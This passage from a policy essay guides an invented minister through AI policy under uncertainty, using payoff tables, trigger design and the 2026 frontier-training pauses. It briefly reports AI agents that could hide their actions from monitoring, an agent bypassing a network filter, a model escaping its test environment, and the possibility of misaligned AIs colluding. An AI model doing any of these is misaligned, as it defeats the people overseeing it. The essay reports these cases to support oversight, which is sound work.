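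A plan that only promises to "monitor developments" or "keep the matter under review" is a warning sign if it gives no date for the next review, no observation that would lead to action and no person responsible. The minister could ask the monitoring staff what they might have seen in the past year that would have changed their recommendation. If they can't think of anything, they are planning as if transformative AI will never arrive.

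## Choosing public policy when the positions remain in dispute

The minister has to choose policies while her advisers still disagree, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts will ever reach a consensus on AI's risks. She can start with policies that make sense whichever adviser is right, which means considering three cases. Arrival is *early* if transformative AI comes within about five years, *late* if it comes suddenly after that, and *gradual* if AI's effects spread over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

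### Measures that both sides support

In their November 2025 statement in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" teams agreed on several policies as well as on predictions. For five of these policies, the table gives a reason in each case.

| Measure | Early arrival | Late arrival | Gradual arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and outside audits | Officials learn how capable the newest models are | Auditors gain years of practice before the stakes are highest | Regulators and customers find faults in ordinary products |
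| Technical experts in government | Someone can understand a warning and respond within weeks | Agencies can keep up as AI changes | Ministries buy and regulate AI more competently |
| Alignment research | The next few models are safer | Researchers have time to find methods that work on much stronger AI | Products do what their users want more reliably |
| No AI control of critical systems | A misaligned model has less power to do harm | Organisations don't come to depend on AI they can't yet trust | An ordinary software error can't shut down a power grid |
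| Watching for secret rapid progress | Governments find out while they can still act | Long records make a change of pace easier to spot | The same records help people study how AI improves |

The teams support some of these measures for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment one useful safeguard among several. The *AI 2027* team thinks the other safeguards will fail as AI becomes much more capable than people, making alignment essential. The teams also disagree about whether AI that improves itself would cause explosive progress, but agree that it would be dangerous for a company to keep such progress secret.

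There is already some evidence that audits find problems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the auditors had not verified this. A law on audits should therefore give auditors the right to return and verify such fixes.

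The statement doesn't settle how much to spend or how soon. A minister who expects early arrival would want auditors inside the companies this year, while one who expects gradual change might phase them in.

### Restricting access or building resilience

The sides disagree about *nonproliferation*, which means limiting how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI. Examples include export controls on chips, licence requirements for building advanced models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

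Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits do harm if AI is a normal technology. With fewer companies selling advanced AI, more products would depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all. They cite the computer worms of the 2000s, which targeted Microsoft Windows because so many people used it. Fewer researchers would be able to study the best models closely, and a country that relied on restrictions would be badly prepared if someone stole a model.

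In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that the best models are at most a few months ahead of what the public can use. They accept that restrictions may be useful for giving defenders those months to prepare, but to gain more time, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps require approval for every new release. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

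Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project reply that resilience may not work against misaligned AI. If the defender's AI is misaligned too, it might make a deal with the attacker's. They also doubt that spreading AI widely helps governments respond to a crisis. After a terrorist attack, for example, officials could tighten financial sanctions more easily if money moved through a few large banks than if it moved through thousands of cryptocurrencies.

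They deny wanting to ban open models while leaving companies alone. They expect companies' own models to become dangerous long before open ones, so they would start with treaties and rules for companies. That narrows the dispute, but Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting open models, while admitting that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

If a government restricts AI and AI turns out to be a normal technology, people lose useful products, a few companies gain power, and the state acquires powers it didn't need. If a government relies on resilience and progress is abrupt, its hospitals and power grids may be poorly defended when AI becomes dangerous, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. The first mistake is easier to reverse, because a later government can repeal licensing rules. But Kapoor and Narayanan expect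 demands for state powers over AI to grow with each new model, so repeal may be difficult too.

The usual way to compare these mistakes is to multiply the harm from each by its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this because there are no similar past events from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and no precise model of how one would happen. Alexander and his colleagues answer that the same is true of nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an ordinary risk. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for the probability of a nuclear war before 2050 ranges from 16% to 40%. Alexander and his colleagues also recall that in early March 2020, some people thought a COVID pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions.

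Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the probabilities are poorly grounded. But the minister still has to set policy, and it helps to know which of her choices depend on the probabilities.

### Three policies in an invented example

Suppose the minister is considering three policies: preparing only for early arrival, building capacity and naming triggers for stronger action, or waiting. The payoffs in the table are invented. Higher numbers are better, and a negative number means the policy does more harm than good.

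| Policy | Early | Late | Gradual | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of each case | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | |
| Prepare only for early arrival | 8 | 3 | −2 | 2.5 |
| Build capacity with triggers | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Wait | −6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Building capacity has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.6, the highest of the three. She can test how much this result depends on the probabilities by raising the chance of early arrival and shrinking the other two in proportion. Preparing only for early arrival becomes the best policy once that chance exceeds about 53%. If she raises the chance of gradual arrival instead, waiting becomes best above about 79%. Her advisers can therefore disagree a good deal about the probabilities without changing the decision.

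Another rule, *minimax regret*, needs no probabilities. It measures regret as in the funder's example and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Policy | Early | Late | Gradual | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare only for early arrival | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Build capacity with triggers | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Wait | 14 | 6 | 0 | 14 |

This rule also favours building capacity, whatever the probabilities. That is useful when nobody trusts the probabilities, but it is a fault when there is good evidence. If the minister were 99% sure that AI would arrive early, the rule would still favour building capacity, and she would give up about 3 points by following it.

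Adding a policy she would never adopt can also change which policy minimax regret recommends. Suppose someone proposes that the state take over every AI company, with payoffs of 12, −5 and −10. The largest regret from building capacity rises to 7, because its payoff in the early case is now compared with 12 instead of 8. The largest regret from preparing only for early arrival stays at 6, so the rule now recommends that policy, even though the takeover itself is ruled out by its largest regret of 14. Ranking policies by expected payoff avoids this problem but requires her to settle on probabilities.

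### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed a method for problems like this one. In their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes describe *deep uncertainty*, in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value them. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their opponents about all three.

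In *robust decision making*, analysts start with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. They test it by computer under a very large number of combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and revise it to cope with them. They want a policy that does reasonably well across a wide range of futures, even if another would do better in any one of them. Decision makers consider probabilities at the end, when they ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be to change their choice.

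Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" policies have a similar aim. In the invented example, building capacity is the only option with a positive payoff in all three cases.

The minister can test that policy by changing its payoffs. Its payoff of 5 points under early arrival depends on the triggers working in time. If they work too late, that payoff falls to 0, and preparing only for early arrival becomes the better choice once the chance of early arrival exceeds about 30%, instead of 53%. At her own estimate of 20%, she should still build capacity. Someone who thinks early arrival is 40% likely should build capacity only if the triggers are fast enough, so the triggers need careful design.

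### How to write a trigger

A usable trigger has five parts: an indicator, a threshold, someone who decides, an action, and an estimate of the time needed. The minister's trigger might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Part | The minister's trigger |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Length of research task that AI completes half the time, as measured by independent testers |
| Threshold | 11 working days |
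| Who decides | The head of the government's AI office |
| Action | Place inspectors in the leading companies and put emergency procedures into force |
| Time needed | Three months to measure, one to decide and six to act |

The threshold follows from the time needed. Suppose the minister wants the inspectors in place before AI can complete a three-month research project, or about 65 working days. She needs ten months' notice. If task length doubles every four months, it doubles 2.5 times in ten months, which makes it 5.7 times longer. She therefore has to act when AI can do tasks of 65 ÷ 5.7, or about 11 working days. In general,

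threshold = level to prepare for ÷ 2^(time needed ÷ doubling time).

If AI begins to speed up its own research and the doubling time falls to two months, the threshold drops to two working days. A trigger that was early enough when the minister wrote it can become far too late, so she should recalculate it whenever the trend changes. The trigger also works only if testers can still measure tasks of that length, and METR has found that AI's abilities are getting harder to measure.

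A low threshold causes more false alarms. One solution is to use it only for cheap, reversible actions, such as training inspectors, and to set a higher threshold for costly ones. Policymakers should also specify what would end the action when they set the trigger.

Companies' recent proposals for limiting AI often leave out the threshold at which the limits would apply. Dario Amodei wants regulators to be able to block models that pass certain levels of capability without corresponding improvements in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he suggests no values for these levels and would let a qualified agency set them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) notes that he doesn't name a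 first limit either, and that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone might therefore miss a dangerous model.

### Would Anthropic's waiting rule act in time?

One example is a rule Anthropic adopted for itself in 2026. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes an experimental 14-day wait after the company trains a new leading model. During the wait, staff may use the model for safety work but not for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days and allowing an agency to extend the period.

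The indicator is the completion of a model that advances the frontier. Anthropic decides whether a model counts, and the action begins at once. The design is good in one respect, because nobody has to prove the model is dangerous before the wait begins.

The 14-day wait is short for its purpose, which is to let people study a model before it helps to build the next one. METR's investigation of how fast Anthropic was speeding up took 77 days. If a similar investigation began when a model was ready, it would end 63 days after Anthropic had started using the model in its research. A 90-day wait would leave 13 days to spare, but a 60-day wait would end 17 days too soon unless the agency extended it. The comparison is rough because METR was investigating a whole company, and people may be able to test a single model much faster. Even so, 14 days looks too short for a thorough outside review, though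 long enough for the company's own checks.

Some triggers have to work much faster. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent got around a network filter and reached an outside chatbot. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff received it three minutes later. That was fast enough for a minor incident but might be too slow for a more capable agent, especially one that could hide its actions in the way METR and Redwood found possible.

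### How far the pauses of 2026 could move the date

The arrival date, which the minister has so far treated as something to predict, depends partly on what companies and governments do. Amodei makes the same point about risk in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), where he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

Both leading companies slowed down in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. That pause lasted a little over two weeks. OpenAI paused again for 11 days after the September incident, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It has trained its leading models without live internet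 access since 1 October. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't said which improvements would justify restoring it.

Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It says no safety incident caused the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

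These pauses are short compared with what Amodei hopes for. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

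The next table shows how such delays would change the forecasts of the minister's three invented advisers if every developer slowed down equally. Each whole forecast would then move later by the length of the delay.

| Forecast | Chance within five years | With a six-week delay | With a one-year delay | With a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median 5 years | 50% | 49% | 42% | 32% |
| Median 12 years | 21% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
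| Median 30 years | 5% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Combined | 25% | 25% | 20% | 14% |

A six-week delay would hardly change the combined chance that transformative AI arrives before a five-year training programme finishes. A two-year delay would cut that chance from 25% to 14%.

One company can't produce a two-year delay alone. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, if one company stopped, a rival would reach the same point a few months later, and if all the American companies stopped, a Chinese company would do so within about a year. A two-year delay would therefore probably need China's cooperation. This estimate could understate the effect of an American pause, because companies that are behind learn from the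 leaders and might slow down too. It could also overstate the effect, because a company that keeps collecting chips and ideas during a pause may move faster afterwards.

Because policy can change when transformative AI arrives, the minister could ask each adviser for two probability distributions over the arrival date, one assuming that companies race and one assuming that governments enforce a slowdown.

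A related flaw in the payoff table is that it measures how well each policy works in each case, but not how good or bad the case itself is. Suppose a slowdown moved five percentage points of probability from early to late arrival. The expected payoff of preparing only for early arrival would fall from 2.5 to 2.25, as if the extra time had done harm. To judge a slowdown, she would have to add an estimate of how much better off people are when AI arrives late.

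### Objections to slowing down

Many critics distrust the people calling for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but argues that Anthropic shouldn't set the pace of a race it is winning. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere. He says Amodei wants exemptions from competition law so that leading companies can coordinate, and calls this a cartel. The investor David Sacks says companies that fear superintelligence can simply agree not to build it.

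These are good reasons not to leave the pace to the companies, and Amodei now says that only a law can make all of them comply. But Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that the plan depends entirely on a regulator that nobody has made trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar worry about central control. Someone who trusts neither companies nor regulators could still support outside evaluators who report publicly but have no power to stop a model.

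Outsiders also can't verify the delay at Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in an October document for investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Some delay therefore probably did occur, but a rival can't check how long it was and so has little reason to slow down in return.

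Others fear losing to rivals. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto reports that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Some people who expect a great deal of AI also oppose slowing down. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI, but concludes that because AI is so powerful, the West mustn't slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. If the United States leads China by 6 to 12 months, a six-week pause by every American company would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. That loss would be real but bearable, whereas a year's pause by the United States alone could use up the whole lead.

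A slowdown would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a two-year delay would lead to many deaths, and it would have to reduce risk enough to justify them. If transformative AI arrives gradually, a slowdown would still lead to some of these deaths, with much less to gain.

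In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi considers even the best current safety practices woefully inadequate and argues that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself.

The minister has to decide now whether to make it possible to slow AI down, but she can decide later whether to do so. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Ways to verify a pause take years to develop, so a government should start on them early. If AI's effects turn out to be gradual, the government will have paid for tools it didn't need, and officials may be tempted to use them anyway. Parliament could reduce that temptation by setting out in law the conditions for using the tools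 and when their use must end.
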